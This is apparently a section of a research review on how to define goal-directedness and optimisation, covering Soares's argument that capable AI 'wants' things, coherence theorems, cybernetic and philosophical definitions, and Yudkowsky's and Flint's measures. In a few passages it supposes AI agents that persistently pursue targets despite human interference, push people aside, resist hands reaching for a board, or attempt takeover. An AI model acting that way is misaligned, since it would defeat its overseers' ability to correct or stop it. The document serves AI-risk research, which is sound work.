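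Another commenter accepts Soares's argument for plans that meet surprises as they are carried out, but doubts that it applies to design. A model might design a rocket in one pass, the way language models often answer questions. Human engineers would then build a prototype, discover what they had left out of the specification and ask the model again. If this works, the persistence comes from the engineers, and the model doesn't have the property at all. The usual reply is that designing also involves a series of surprises, because designers try something, see it fail and change course. That seems right for large projects, where each discovery determines what to do next, but less convincing for designs that a model can get nearly right the first time. How large a design a model could produce in one pass is an open question.

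### Systems whose target people can choose

A language model agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and carries it out. By 2023 such agents could change their approach when something went wrong, so by Soares's definition they wanted things. Christiano mainly objected that this kind of wanting isn't enough for the arguments about risk, which depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. If a new prompt gives the agent a new target, people can control what it wants. Christiano accused Soares of relying on two meanings of "want". In one, any system that completes a long task wanted the result by definition. In the other, a system that wants something will undermine attempts to test it.

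Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who defended the post, replied that a want people can see and choose is still a want, and that Soares had not said it must be hidden or uncontrollable. Kokotajlo describes Soares's claim correctly, though Christiano is right that the danger depends on more than whether a system has wants. The planning robot is robustly goal-directed towards whichever address in the directory people enter, so this objection doesn't show that a system can be capable without this property.

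The objection is also weaker than it was in 2023. One supporter was reassured that people wrote the prompts and the surrounding program, and could read the agent's intermediate goals in its written reasoning. But the supporter expected this to change if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. An agent trained this way may still follow its prompt, but there is less reason to assume that the prompt is its only source of goals.

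A critic of Gillen and Barnett objects that they treat goals as fixed outcomes plus fixed constraints. An agent's goal might instead refer to a concept that the agent refines over time, partly from human feedback. For example, an assistant might aim at "what my employer would approve of" and keep learning what that is. The objection challenges the assumption that an agent's understanding of its target stays fixed while its abilities grow. It doesn't rule out robust goal-directed behaviour, because the assistant could be as persistent as any other agent.

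Another critic argues that, in principle, a system could aim to produce correct scientific results without choosing them for their effects on the world, just as a chess program aims at checkmate without protecting its computer. Gillen and Barnett's own examples of hard tasks include the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, and a commenter on their report notes that the systems involved showed no sign of attempting a takeover. This is evidence against their prediction that systems able to do such work will be dangerously misaligned. It doesn't show that the systems lacked goal-directedness, because finding a long proof also involves abandoning failed approaches and trying others. A proof can be completed on paper, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks in which people can get in the way, such as curing cancer, which requires laboratories,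 suppliers and patients.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, accepts the link between long tasks and wanting in a 2024 review of Soares's post. He notes that language models' failure to pursue long-term goals by themselves reassures people worried about AI but is a problem for people trying to build an AI that can run a company. Progress in overcoming this failure makes the safety problem worse. Byrnes still sees possible solutions, such as an agent that wants to finish its task but wants even more to act with integrity.

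### Do coherence theorems force it?

Some people have tried to show, without considering any particular task, that capable agents must be goal-directed. They start from coherence arguments, which show that an agent whose preferences break certain rules can suffer a sure loss. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, strongly enough to pay a penny for each swap. Starting with an apple, they will pay to swap it for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple again, leaving them three pennies poorer.

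According to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent whose preferences between gambles obey a few coherence rules acts as if it were maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of its utility function. A superintelligent agent would presumably notice and correct any failure of coherence that people could spot, so it should look to people like an expected-utility maximiser. People dispute whether this implies goal-directed, and therefore dangerous, behaviour.

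Rohin Shah answers that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. For any policy, one can define a function of the history *h* and the next action *a*:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

The policy scores 1 at every step, the maximum possible. The replaying robot maximises a function that rewards each move on its list, even when a barrier blocks its way. A robot that only twitches maximises a function that rewards twitching. Neither robot is goal-directed in the ordinary sense, and nobody can exploit either with a cycle of trades.

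The construction needs a small change if a run can end early. Suppose a robot's policy drives it off a loading dock after ten moves, giving it a score of 10. A robot that swerved on the tenth move and then followed the policy for another hundred would score 109, so the original policy would no longer score highest. Giving no points after the first departure from the policy fixes this, because the second robot then scores only 9.

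*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, by the research group AI Impacts, accepts Shah's conclusion that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also calls Shah's argument "technically sound", but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directedness.

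One could look for a connection by letting the utility function depend only on the state of the world, not on the agent's history or actions, which rules out Shah's construction. Shah responds that we would then need a reason to expect an AI to have such preferences, and the theorem doesn't provide one. In a world without chance, the theorem requires little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes, and it would be strange if danger followed from that alone.

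Yudkowsky attributes this to training. Developers score AI systems on later outcomes, so a strategy that goes round in circles and wastes resources scores poorly, and training removes it. This is a good argument, but it depends mostly on a fact about training, the same kind of fact that supports the argument from difficult tasks.

A dispute between two commenters about an imaginary classroom shows the difference. One describes pupils who play a pretend stock market but only want the prices to show funny numbers such as 666. Because they don't care about the money, they have no reason to trade coherently in terms of money, and their trades will offer easy profits to anyone who wants them. The other replies that these pupils will soon run out of money, leaving the market to those who trade coherently. That is true if at least one pupil wants to win and the game removes those who lose. Training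 on outcomes can similarly filter AI systems, but no theorem guarantees that developers will train every capable system that way.

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* defends a middle position, that coherence pushes agents towards goal-directedness without guaranteeing it. For example, one commenter on Shah's argument suggests that the goal-directed part of an agent will tend to eliminate behaviour that gets in its way. Shah thinks this is probably right, but says proving it would require assumptions about the rest of the agent.

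## How did cyberneticians and philosophers define goal-seeking?

Between the 1940s and the 1970s, engineers and philosophers proposed definitions of goal-seeking that are close to Soares's test for wanting, which is whether a system causes an outcome despite many kinds of obstacle. They wanted to describe homing torpedoes, thermostats and hunting animals in the same terms. They also wanted to avoid an old puzzle about purpose. If a torpedo turns left because it will hit the ship, a future event seems to cause a present one.

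### Torpedoes, clocks and feedback

The best-known early definition comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. They helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Their definitions are purely behavioural. They call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches "a definite correlation in time ..." with another object or event.

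A torpedo that steers towards a ship behaves purposefully by this definition. A clock doesn't, although somebody built it for a purpose, because its hands keep going round and their movement has no final condition.

The torpedo steers by negative feedback, in which an error produces an action that reduces the error. *The Engineering of Purpose* explains the principle with a toilet cistern. When the water is too low, a float sinks and opens a valve. As the tank fills, the float rises and closes the valve. The valve responds only to the present water level, so there is no puzzle about future causes.

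A torpedo can do the same with its heading. Suppose it points 20 degrees to the left of the ship, and each correction turns it by half the remaining error. The error shrinks to 10 degrees, then 5, then 2.5. If a current pushes the torpedo off course, the same rule reduces the new error, so the torpedo needs no separate instructions for currents.

Feedback can also increase the error. If each correction is two and a half times the error, a torpedo heading 20 degrees left of its target swings to 30 degrees right, then 45 left, then 67.5 right, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare such a machine with patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. When these patients lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. According to *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025), Wiener started from the machines and asked Rosenblueth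 whether any illness caused such swings, and Rosenblueth recognised it immediately.

Some purposeful acts are too fast for this kind of control. A snake can't correct its strike once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour that feedback guides along the way. They also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which seems to contradict the snake example. Nahas suggests that the snake needs a signal from its prey only to start, whereas the torpedo needs signals throughout. The replaying robot resembles another example from Rosenblueth and colleagues, a machine that can't sense light but that someone has aimed at a lamp.

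Behaviour guided by feedback can also be predictive. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, while a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict both the target's path and the stone's, which Rosenblueth and colleagues call second-order prediction. Prediction lets a system deal with a perturbation before it causes an error.

### Taylor's criticism

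Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, points out that a static object, such as a lamp post, then shows behaviour whenever something moves past it. This barely affects their definition of purposeful behaviour, which must also be active, meaning that the object supplies the energy for it.

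Taylor's complaint about the word "correlation" is more serious. The 1943 paper never defines it, and in ordinary use it means only that two things are mutually related in some way. A clockwork toy that runs until it hits a wall supplies its own energy and ends up in a definite spatial relation to the wall, so the definition allows an observer to call the wall its goal. Rejecting this example because nobody built the toy to hit walls would rely on the builder's purpose, which the clock example was supposed to have set aside.

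The narrower definition, of teleological behaviour, requires feedback throughout. This excludes the toy, because its distance from the wall does not affect how it moves. Taylor's criticism therefore defeats only the broad definition, of purposeful behaviour.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor's objections, Rosenblueth and Wiener imagine a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They ask what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a person or instruments are steering. The example supports them, since the man has the same reason to jump aside in either case. But, as Nahas notes, they also counted the behaviour of passive things such as a compass needle as purposeful. This concession weakened their case, because a needle settles towards north much as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl.

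### Plasticity, directive correlation and compensating parts

Several philosophers tried to define goal-seeking by its result, whether feedback or something else produces it. R. B. Braithwaite proposed in 1953 that the mark of goal-directed behaviour is plasticity, which means reaching the same goal under a variety of circumstances. He called the range of circumstances in which a system succeeds the system's variancy. The replaying robot's variancy includes only the days when its usual route is open, while the planning robot's includes every day when some route is open.

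Unlike the 1943 definition, Braithwaite's uses the idea of a variancy to distinguish systems by the range of conditions they can cope with. A torpedo that can hit only stationary ships in calm water and one that can hit a zigzagging ship in a storm may both use negative feedback, but the second has a larger variancy. The variancy is an early version of what this report calls an environment class.

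Gerd Sommerhoff's concept of directive correlation, published in 1950, adds an explanation of why the success isn't luck. In directive correlation, a system's behaviour matches its environment, and both depend on the same earlier event. In the office building, the owners' decision about where to put the parcel point affects the position of the shelves and, through the directory, the planning robot's route. The shelves can be in the east or the west wing, and the route can lead to either, so there are four combinations. The parcel arrives only in the two where the route leads to the wing with the shelves. Whichever wing the owners choose, their decision produces one of those two.

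A replaying robot that always drives east will also deliver the parcel if the shelves are in the east wing. But if the owners had chosen the west wing, it would still have driven east. Tugby (2024) observes in *The property of goal-directedness* that Sommerhoff's definition is counterfactual, meaning that it depends on what would have happened in other circumstances as well as what did happen. A robot's single delivery can therefore count as goal-directed even if it never makes another.

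The American philosopher Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with persistence and added a condition on the system's parts. Tugby defines persistence as compensating for disturbances within some range so that the system stays on its path to the outcome. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses Nagel's main biological example, in which the body keeps the water content of the blood at about 90%. The kidneys excrete more water after a person drinks a lot and less after heavy sweating.

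How much the person drinks and how fast the kidneys work are partly independent. At any given moment the kidneys could be working at a different rate, as they may be in someone with kidney disease. Nagel took this condition from Sommerhoff and called it orthogonality. It means that the compensation comes from how the parts are organised and isn't simply the result of a physical law. Applying Nagel's definition requires knowing something about how the system works, while Braithwaite's requires only a record of successes.

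### A ball in a bowl

Braithwaite's definition counts a ball in a bowl as goal-seeking, although most people would say the ball is just falling. It counts because the ball reaches the same state from many starting points and despite disturbances: it comes to rest at the bottom wherever in the bowl it is released, and rolls back if someone pushes it up the side.

The 1943 definition excludes the ball because gravity or the push supplies the energy, but this reason fails once compass needles count as purposeful. Requiring negative feedback may not exclude the ball either, since moving it up the side creates a force in the opposite direction. In *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, Wimsatt (1970) remarks that both sides of the debate accepted the concept on more or less intuitive grounds, and intuition doesn't settle whether the ball has feedback.

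Sommerhoff and Nagel use the independence condition to exclude the ball. Given the shape of the bowl and the position of the ball, physical laws fix the force that pulls the ball back. Okasha finds the condition somewhat obscure. It is clearer for the governor of a steam engine, which Nagel did count as goal-directed. The governor has spinning weights that move outwards as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. It also obeys physical laws, but an engineer can disconnect the weights from the valve and leave both in working order. There is no similar link to cut between the ball's position and the force on it.

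Whether a definition should exclude the ball depends on what the definition is for. Some definitions that treat the whole physical system as one unit deliberately include it. Someone interested in how systems handle obstacles can still define goal-seeking by behaviour, but test it with harder perturbations. For example, if a ridge runs across the side of the bowl, the ball may stay behind it, whereas the planning robot looks for a way round.

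### Missing and impossible goals

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the opposite problem in 1959, that the definitions leave out behaviour that clearly has a goal. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) gives his examples of people who search for the Holy Grail or the philosopher's stone. Neither object exists, so neither can send a signal to guide the search.

This objection defeats one of the two forms of the 1943 definition. Rosenblueth and colleagues first write that some signals from the goal are necessary, but later they describe the error as the difference between the object's present state and the final state, which doesn't require a signal from the goal. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 15 corrects the error without a signal from a room at 20, which doesn't exist yet. Similarly, a knight looking for the Grail could be correcting the error of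 not having it.

But an error has to be measured against some standard, and the knight's standard can only be an idea in the knight's head. Okasha concludes that behaviour alone leaves the goal undetermined, and that the most promising common feature of goal-directed processes is an inner state that represents the goal. To accept this is to give up the 1943 paper's method of ignoring internal structure. (Lee and McShea class that paper's account as mechanistic because it relies on feedback, but Nahas's behaviourist reading fits the text better.)

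The Grail example also defeats Braithwaite's definition, because the knight cannot succeed under any circumstances. More ordinary failures are a problem too, such as Scheffler's example, discussed by Tugby, of a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. Under a counterfactual definition, the cat can count as seeking a mouse because it would have caught one if one had appeared. Experiments can test such claims. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that plankton that move up and down each day aim at a constant level of light, because they respond to artificial lamps. This goal differs from the movement's evolutionary benefit, which Wright took to be a steady supply of oxygen.

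Counterfactual definitions also have problems. The cat would have gone for a bowl of cream too, although it wasn't waiting for cream. And if its owner would have offered it salmon as soon as a mouse appeared, it wouldn't have caught the mouse, although it was waiting for one. Tugby describes another problem, which arises when "unless there is an obstacle" is added to the definition. If an obstacle is anything that prevents success, the definition means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it. Listing the obstacles in advance makes the claim informative again, but it then applies only to a specified class of environments and no longer defines goal-seeking in general.

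The philosopher Douglas Ehring objected that Nagel's definition can't handle impossible goals, because it requires a system to be able to adjust its parts so that it reaches the goal. Someone trying to build a perpetual motion machine can't do this. The same case is a counterexample to Braithwaite's and Sommerhoff's definitions, which also depend on success in some range of circumstances. Definitions based on error correction handle it better, since the inventor can change the design after seeing each wheel slow down.

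Robust goal-directed behaviour by definition includes reaching the target, so the knight and the inventor aren't counterexamples to it. But they show why failure is poor evidence that an agent is harmless. An agent that can never reach its target may still use up a lot of resources, or push people aside, while it tries.

### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea postpone the search for a definition. They take systems that people generally agree are goal-directed, assume that the goal is known, and measure how the systems move. Persistence is

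P = (G/N − R) ÷ (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and R is the share of moves that would do so by chance. The formula has the same form as Everitt and colleagues' score, except that the best result is a perfect one. A random mover scores about 0, and a system that gets closer with every move scores 1.

R depends on the surroundings. On a grid, two of the four available moves may lead closer to the goal, which makes R one half. At an edge, only one of three may, which makes R one third. In some corners every available move leads closer, so even a random mover would get closer, R is 1 and persistence is undefined.

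Plasticity is

Q = 1/S

where S is the slope of a line relating the length of the path to the starting distance. A system that always heads straight for the goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. If its paths are twice as long as the starting distance, the slope is 2 and the plasticity is 0.5. This differs from Braithwaite's plasticity, which is about whether the system arrives at all. Lee and McShea made the change because a random walker on an unbounded line or flat grid will eventually reach any goal, so arrival alone doesn't distinguish it from a goal-directed system.

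Their first demonstration uses recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* in a narrow channel with a chemical attractant, more concentrated towards one end. The bacteria swim in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point them in a random new direction, and the runs are longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea divided the channel into bands and checked every half second whether each bacterium had moved up the gradient. In one band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves went the right way, a share of 0.5227. Half would do so by chance, so

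P = (0.5227 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.045

Persistence was about 0.04 over most of the channel. The values at the two ends differed, probably because the method lost some tracks there. Plasticity was 0.714 for bacteria heading for one line across the channel and 0.502 for a line further up the gradient. The plasticity figures may be too high, because they include only bacteria that reached the line while the camera was following them, and bacteria on long, winding paths were more likely to drop out. Lee and McShea acknowledge this selection but see no reason to expect a systematic bias in the slope.

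In the second demonstration, a person moved one finger over a metal plate, marked with a 17 by 9 grid, to find a hidden source of heat. Over 40 runs, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances up to about 12 grid units. It was highest within about four units of the source, where the person could feel the warmth. Farther away, the person searched at random or covered unexplored parts of the plate. Plasticity was only 0.176, because each extra unit of starting distance added almost six steps to the path. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) argue that goal-directed things generally depend on a surrounding field, like the warmth here or the sound that spreads from a ship to a torpedo.

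The bacteria thus had low persistence and fairly high plasticity, and the person had the reverse. The measures can diverge because persistence counts moves in the right direction, regardless of how much progress each one makes. Someone who walks towards a goal in small zigzags may get slightly closer with nearly every step but walk a very long way. Someone else may wander at random most of the time but cover most of the distance in a few direct bursts. Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components.

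They don't claim that people are more persistent than bacteria, because the two set-ups were too different to compare. They also don't propose a score above which a system counts as goal-directed, so their measures can't settle whether the ball in the bowl is goal-directed. They accept that someone may eventually find a satisfactory definition. The measures require a known and fairly stable goal, and a system whose way of responding doesn't change, so they are poorly suited to an agent that learns during the task.

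They also work badly when the route to the goal first leads away from it. If a barrier forces the planning robot to drive 10 metres away from the parcel point before driving 30 metres towards it, a quarter of its moves count as bad. If R is one half, its persistence on the detour is then only 0.5, even if no shorter route exists. The replaying robot stops at the barrier, and its persistence is 1 if every move until then brought it closer. Its plasticity can't be calculated because it never arrives. Measuring distance along the shortest open route would make the comparison fairer, as would counting how many parcels each robot delivers.

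## Can it be defined for a whole physical system?

To use Lee and McShea's measures, someone has to pick out a moving thing and its goal. But the robot, the parcel and the corridors are all matter that follows the same physical laws, and nothing in those laws distinguishes the part that steers. Some AI researchers have therefore tried to define steering by how unlikely the result was or by how the whole system moves when something disturbs it.

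### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky took the first approach in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes by preference, and a way of saying how large a set of outcomes is, which can be simple counting. Then

optimisation power = −log₂ (share of possible outcomes at least as preferred as the actual one)

The result is in bits, and each extra bit halves the share. Suppose a parcel could end up in any of 1,024 squares on the ground floor of the office building, and squares closer to the parcel point rank higher. A parcel in the best square gives a share of 1/1,024, or 10 bits. A parcel in the eighth-best square gives 8/1,024, or 7 bits. A share of one in a million is about 20 bits.

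The figure measures how surprising so good a result would be if nothing were steering. A parcel that nobody touches stays in the loading bay, but counting squares assumes that it is equally likely to end up anywhere. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore includes a default distribution as a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) suggests using a reference agent as the baseline, possibly one that never interferes.

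One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that the measure ignores the number of attempts. A robot that drops the parcel in random squares until it hits the right one scores the same 10 bits as a robot that drives straight there. Another reader noted that an improbably good result can be evidence that an optimiser didn't produce it. If the planning robot always leaves parcels in the right square, a parcel in the eighth-best square suggests that the robot didn't deliver it, even though that result scores 7 bits.

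### Bottle caps and livers

An improbable outcome doesn't show that anything steered towards it. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, so a ranking that puts the actual sequence first gives it 30 bits of optimization. The wiki page *Defining optimization* lists this as a difficult case, because someone can always declare afterwards that the outcome was the target.

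Yudkowsky's defence is a test of description length. The test justifies assuming a mind with certain preferences only if doing so shortens the total description of the observations and no better description leaves the mind out. A coin that always lands heads fails the test, because "it always lands heads" describes its behaviour as fully as "it wants to land heads".

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Filan criticises a wider family of definitions, in which a system optimises a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. By these definitions, a bottle cap optimises the amount of water in the bottle, because without the cap the water would spill or evaporate. But the cap is only a rigid object that somebody made to keep the water in. Filan credits the example to Abram Demski.

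Filan concedes that Yudkowsky's test excludes the cap, since "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description. But the test could also exclude real optimisers whose mistakes are complicated yet predictable from their source code. Filan therefore adds the example of his liver, which is hard to describe simply. If it stopped working, he couldn't earn money, and it is difficult to think of anything else it could do that would leave him with a higher bank balance. Yet the liver isn't optimising his bank balance.

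Filan later noticed in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that the comparison with a missing system also fails in the other direction. Suppose a second planning robot waits in the loading bay and sets off only if the first one fails. Removing the first robot then makes no difference to whether the parcel arrives, even though that robot steers as well as it did before.

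One of Filan's readers imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms and the goal of staying on its bottle. In ordinary conditions it would do exactly what a normal cap does, but it would stay on in a much wider range of circumstances, including when someone deliberately tried to remove it. This suggests that the definition also needs to include robustness.

### Flint's definition

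In 2020 the AI researcher Alex Flint proposed a definition based on robustness. It applies to a physically closed system that includes both whatever does the optimising and whatever it acts on. Such a system is an optimising system if it tends to evolve towards a target set of configurations (arrangements of its parts) from any configuration in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations.

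For example, a sealed chamber might contain builders, food, materials and a blueprint. If an intruder removes a few walls overnight, the builders replace them the next day, and the chamber still ends up containing the house in the blueprint.

Flint's simplest example is a program that calculates the square root of two. It looks for the number *x* that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible. At each step it works out the slope of this function at its current estimate, then moves the estimate downhill. With a step size of 0.05, the rule is

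new x = x − 0.05 × 4x(x² − 2)

where 4x(x² − 2) is the slope. If the first estimate is 1, the slope is −4 and the next estimate is 1.2. The following estimates are 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410, and they keep approaching the answer, 1.414.

Suppose someone overwrites the estimate with 2 while the program is running. The slope there is 16, so the next estimate is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. The program then goes through 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410 again and reaches the same answer a few steps late. Most programs would crash or produce a wrong answer if someone changed a variable they were using.

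For this function, only some starting estimates lead to 1.414, although Flint writes that the estimate can start at any number the computer can represent. With this step size, any starting estimate between 0 and about 2.6 leads there. An estimate of 0 never moves, because the slope there is 0. An estimate of −1 leads to −1.414, the other square root. With the same step size, an estimate of 4 jumps to −7.2, then to 64.6, and never settles. So even for a program this short, someone has to check how far the basin extends.

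Flint contrasts the program with billiard balls bouncing around a table. The balls also come to rest, but if someone moves one while they are still moving, they stop in a different arrangement. A small push changes a satellite's orbit only slightly, but the satellite does not tend to return to its old orbit. Flint counts neither as an optimising system because neither corrects for the disturbance.

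The bottle cap fails for the same reason. If someone takes a water molecule out of the bottle, the cap doesn't put it back. Flint also says that the basin and the target set are identical here, since both are the arrangements with the water inside. One reader objected that this depends on an arbitrary choice of basin, and imagined a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. In a sealed room, the stray molecules would eventually all hit this cap and end up in the bottle. Drawing the basin around the inside of the bottle would hide this behaviour, so it is safer to start the system outside the target set and see where it goes.

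Flint acknowledges that mathematicians already call such a target set an attractor. A reviewer added that "despite perturbations" is redundant, because a system that is still in its basin after a disturbance will return by definition. This is true of a single disturbance, but if disturbances keep coming, the speed of recovery matters too. For example, a program will never get close to 1.414 if someone overwrites its estimate after every step.

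### A ball, a robot and a tree

Flint's definition counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as an optimising system, much like the ball in a bowl that troubled the philosophers. Flint accepts this and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. The ball optimises only weakly, because a barrier across the slope would stop it, and so would turning it into a cube.

Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system tolerate many more kinds of perturbation, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. But cutting a wire or changing a single bit in the robot's memory could disable it, whereas hardly any change that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill.

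Flint describes optimising systems along three dimensions:

- Robustness: how many features of the system one can disturb, and by how much, before it stops evolving towards the target set.
- Duality: how far one can separate the part that optimises from the part it acts on.
- Retargetability: whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target set while leaving it an optimising system.

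The planning robot and its building score highly on duality, because the robot is clearly separate from the parcel. They are also retargetable, since a small change to the directory sends parcels elsewhere. The square-root program is retargetable too, because replacing the 2 in its formula with a 3 makes it converge on 1.732, the square root of three. No comparably small change sends the ball to another part of the valley.

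A tree is very robust. It grows towards its full size after losing leaves or branches, and may even regrow from a stump, although its final shape will be different. But it has little duality, because no separate part of it makes the rest grow. Its DNA is not a separate optimiser, since DNA does nothing without the cell around it, and damage to the copy in one cell hardly affects the tree. To change the shape of all its leaves, one would have to edit the DNA in all its cells at once.

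Fragility doesn't reliably show which part of a system is the optimiser, because a well-built AI might keep running after losing one of its servers. Flint agreed that it isn't a reliable sign of an AI. Whether a change retargets a system also depends on where it is made. Turning up a thermostat's dial makes a room warmer, and so does making its thermometer read too low. But if someone partly blocks a radiator, the thermostat just leaves the heating on for longer.

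In *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), Alex Altair proposes an experiment for measuring robustness and locating an optimiser. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to fixed rules, and a pattern called a glider gun keeps producing small moving patterns called gliders. One could flip each cell in turn, run the grid for 1,000 steps and count the gliders. Altair expects most flips either to make no difference or to destroy the gun. The cells where a flip destroys the gun would mostly show where the optimiser is. However, a flip in an empty region might create a pattern that drifts over and destroys the gun, even though that region isn't part of the optimiser.

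Flint thinks that "which part is the optimiser?" often has no answer. A person trying to earn money forms an optimising system together with the economy, and the person's liver is one of many parts that system needs. Asking whether the liver is the optimiser is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan replied that a liver does optimise its own tasks in the body, but not income.

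Giving up the question is a problem for AI safety, because people who want to correct a system need to know which part to change. Rohin Shah suggested a way to answer it. An object solves a task if adding it to the task's environment produces an optimising system with the right target set. The planning robot passes this test when added to the building, but a stone doesn't. Accounting software also passes, because an accountant who uses it ends up with correct accounts. Shah would therefore also require the result to be robust to changes in what the people in the system do.

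### The problem of entropy

An unevenly heated metal bar eventually reaches the same temperature throughout, whatever the original pattern of heat. If someone then warms one spot, the heat spreads out again. By Flint's definition, the bar looks like an optimising system. By the same reasoning, so does any closed system, because its entropy (roughly, its disorder) tends to rise towards a maximum.

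Flint replies that the universe as a whole is at best an extremely weak optimising system, because nearly all possible arrangements of particles are close to maximum entropy, so the target set is hardly smaller than the basin. This reply depends on counting arrangements of particles. One reader instead counted large-scale descriptions, such as the temperature in each region. Uniform temperature is only one of a vast number of these descriptions, which would make the universe a very powerful, though slow, optimiser.

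Physics also creates the opposite problem, that no closed system seems to qualify. The basic laws are reversible, so two different exact starting states can't lead to the same exact end state. In Yudkowsky's example of steering, a switch could start at 0 or 1, and an agent makes sure that it ends up at 1. If nothing else changed, both starting states would lead to the same end state, which reversible laws don't allow. The agent therefore has to leave a trace of the switch's starting position somewhere, perhaps by giving off a photon of waste heat if the switch was at 0. The switch and its surroundings together still have two possible end states, even though the switch itself has only one.

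In *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, Daniel C concludes that an agent can optimise only a subsystem. The agent can release the entropy it removes from the subsystem as heat or store it in its own memory. It can also use information it already has. For example, if its memory contains a switch's position, it can flip the switch only when necessary, and the memory preserves the difference between the switch's two possible starting positions.

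This limits how literally one can define optimisation for a whole physical system. The system can include everything involved, but its target set can't be smaller than its basin if one counts the exact states of all its particles. The target set can be smaller only in terms of selected variables, such as the program's estimate or the parcel's position. One of Flint's statements of the definition allows for this by referring to the configuration of "some part of the universe". Flint also suggests assuming an outside power source or setting a time limit, since builders in a sealed chamber eventually run out of food.

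### Black holes, speeding cars and chess sets

A black hole at the centre of a galaxy draws in matter from many starting arrangements. Flint agreed that a galaxy with a large black hole counts as an optimising system, and accepted that the definition therefore isn't yet a good account of agency. The reviewer who called "despite perturbations" redundant similarly objected that if "optimisation risk" covers anything that spreads or grows robustly, it includes pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different remedies from AI. The reviewer thought that an agent must also be able to learn, so that it can steer in many environments without knowing in advance which one it is in.

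The definition also excludes some cases that seem to belong. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target set, because they would always prefer to go faster. Flint's own example of a person earning money has the same problem, since a bank balance has no upper limit.

Other programs calculate the best answer directly. To minimise (x − 3)², a program can work out the slope, 2(x − 3), set it equal to zero and solve for x, which gives x = 3. Unlike the square-root program, it has no running estimate to disturb. A defender of Flint's definition suggested treating the computer's initial state as the starting point, since the computer still moves from there to a state that contains the answer. That makes the program's run a path towards a target, but gives no reason to expect the program to recover if someone changes its calculation partway through. It seems better to accept that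 a system can solve an optimisation problem without showing robust goal-directed behaviour.

Goals of keeping things as they are cause a different problem. One reader imagined a very capable AI that wants only to keep a chess set in a certain position, and stops caring once someone disturbs it. Flint's definition requires a basin larger than the target set, and here the two are the same, so it excludes the AI along with the bottle cap. This is the wrong result if the AI stops every hand that reaches for the board, because it is then highly robust. Testing the system with perturbations would show that robustness.

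Shah and others proposed replacing the target set with a utility function and looking for a robust tendency for utility to rise. This handles the traveller, because we can slow the car down and see whether its speed climbs again. Flint worried that some utility function would fit any system at all, which would make everything an optimiser. A commenter offered a counterexample, a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone takes the rock out, nothing further happens, so the only function that seems to fit is one that values every state equally. Flint accepted this and became more open to the proposal, but wanted a measure of how tightly a utility function constrains a system, which should be zero for a function that values everything equally and close to zero for one that rewards entropy.

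Yudkowsky's formula nearly provides this. If every outcome is equally good, the share of outcomes at least as good as the actual one is 1, and the optimisation power is 0 bits. If higher-entropy outcomes rank higher and each arrangement of particles counts as one outcome, the share is nearly 1 and the power is nearly 0. One could combine Yudkowsky's measure with Flint's emphasis on recovery by disturbing a system in various ways and calculating the bits after each disturbance.

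### What depends on the description

The number of bits would still depend on how someone describes the system. Suppose a description of the parcel's position also includes 100 irrelevant switches that always reset to 0. Each switch doubles the number of starting configurations, while the target set stays the same size. If one counts configurations, a delivery that counted as 10 bits now counts as 110, although the robot has not changed. The reader who raised this problem suggested choosing the simplest description, but expected people to disagree about which is simplest.

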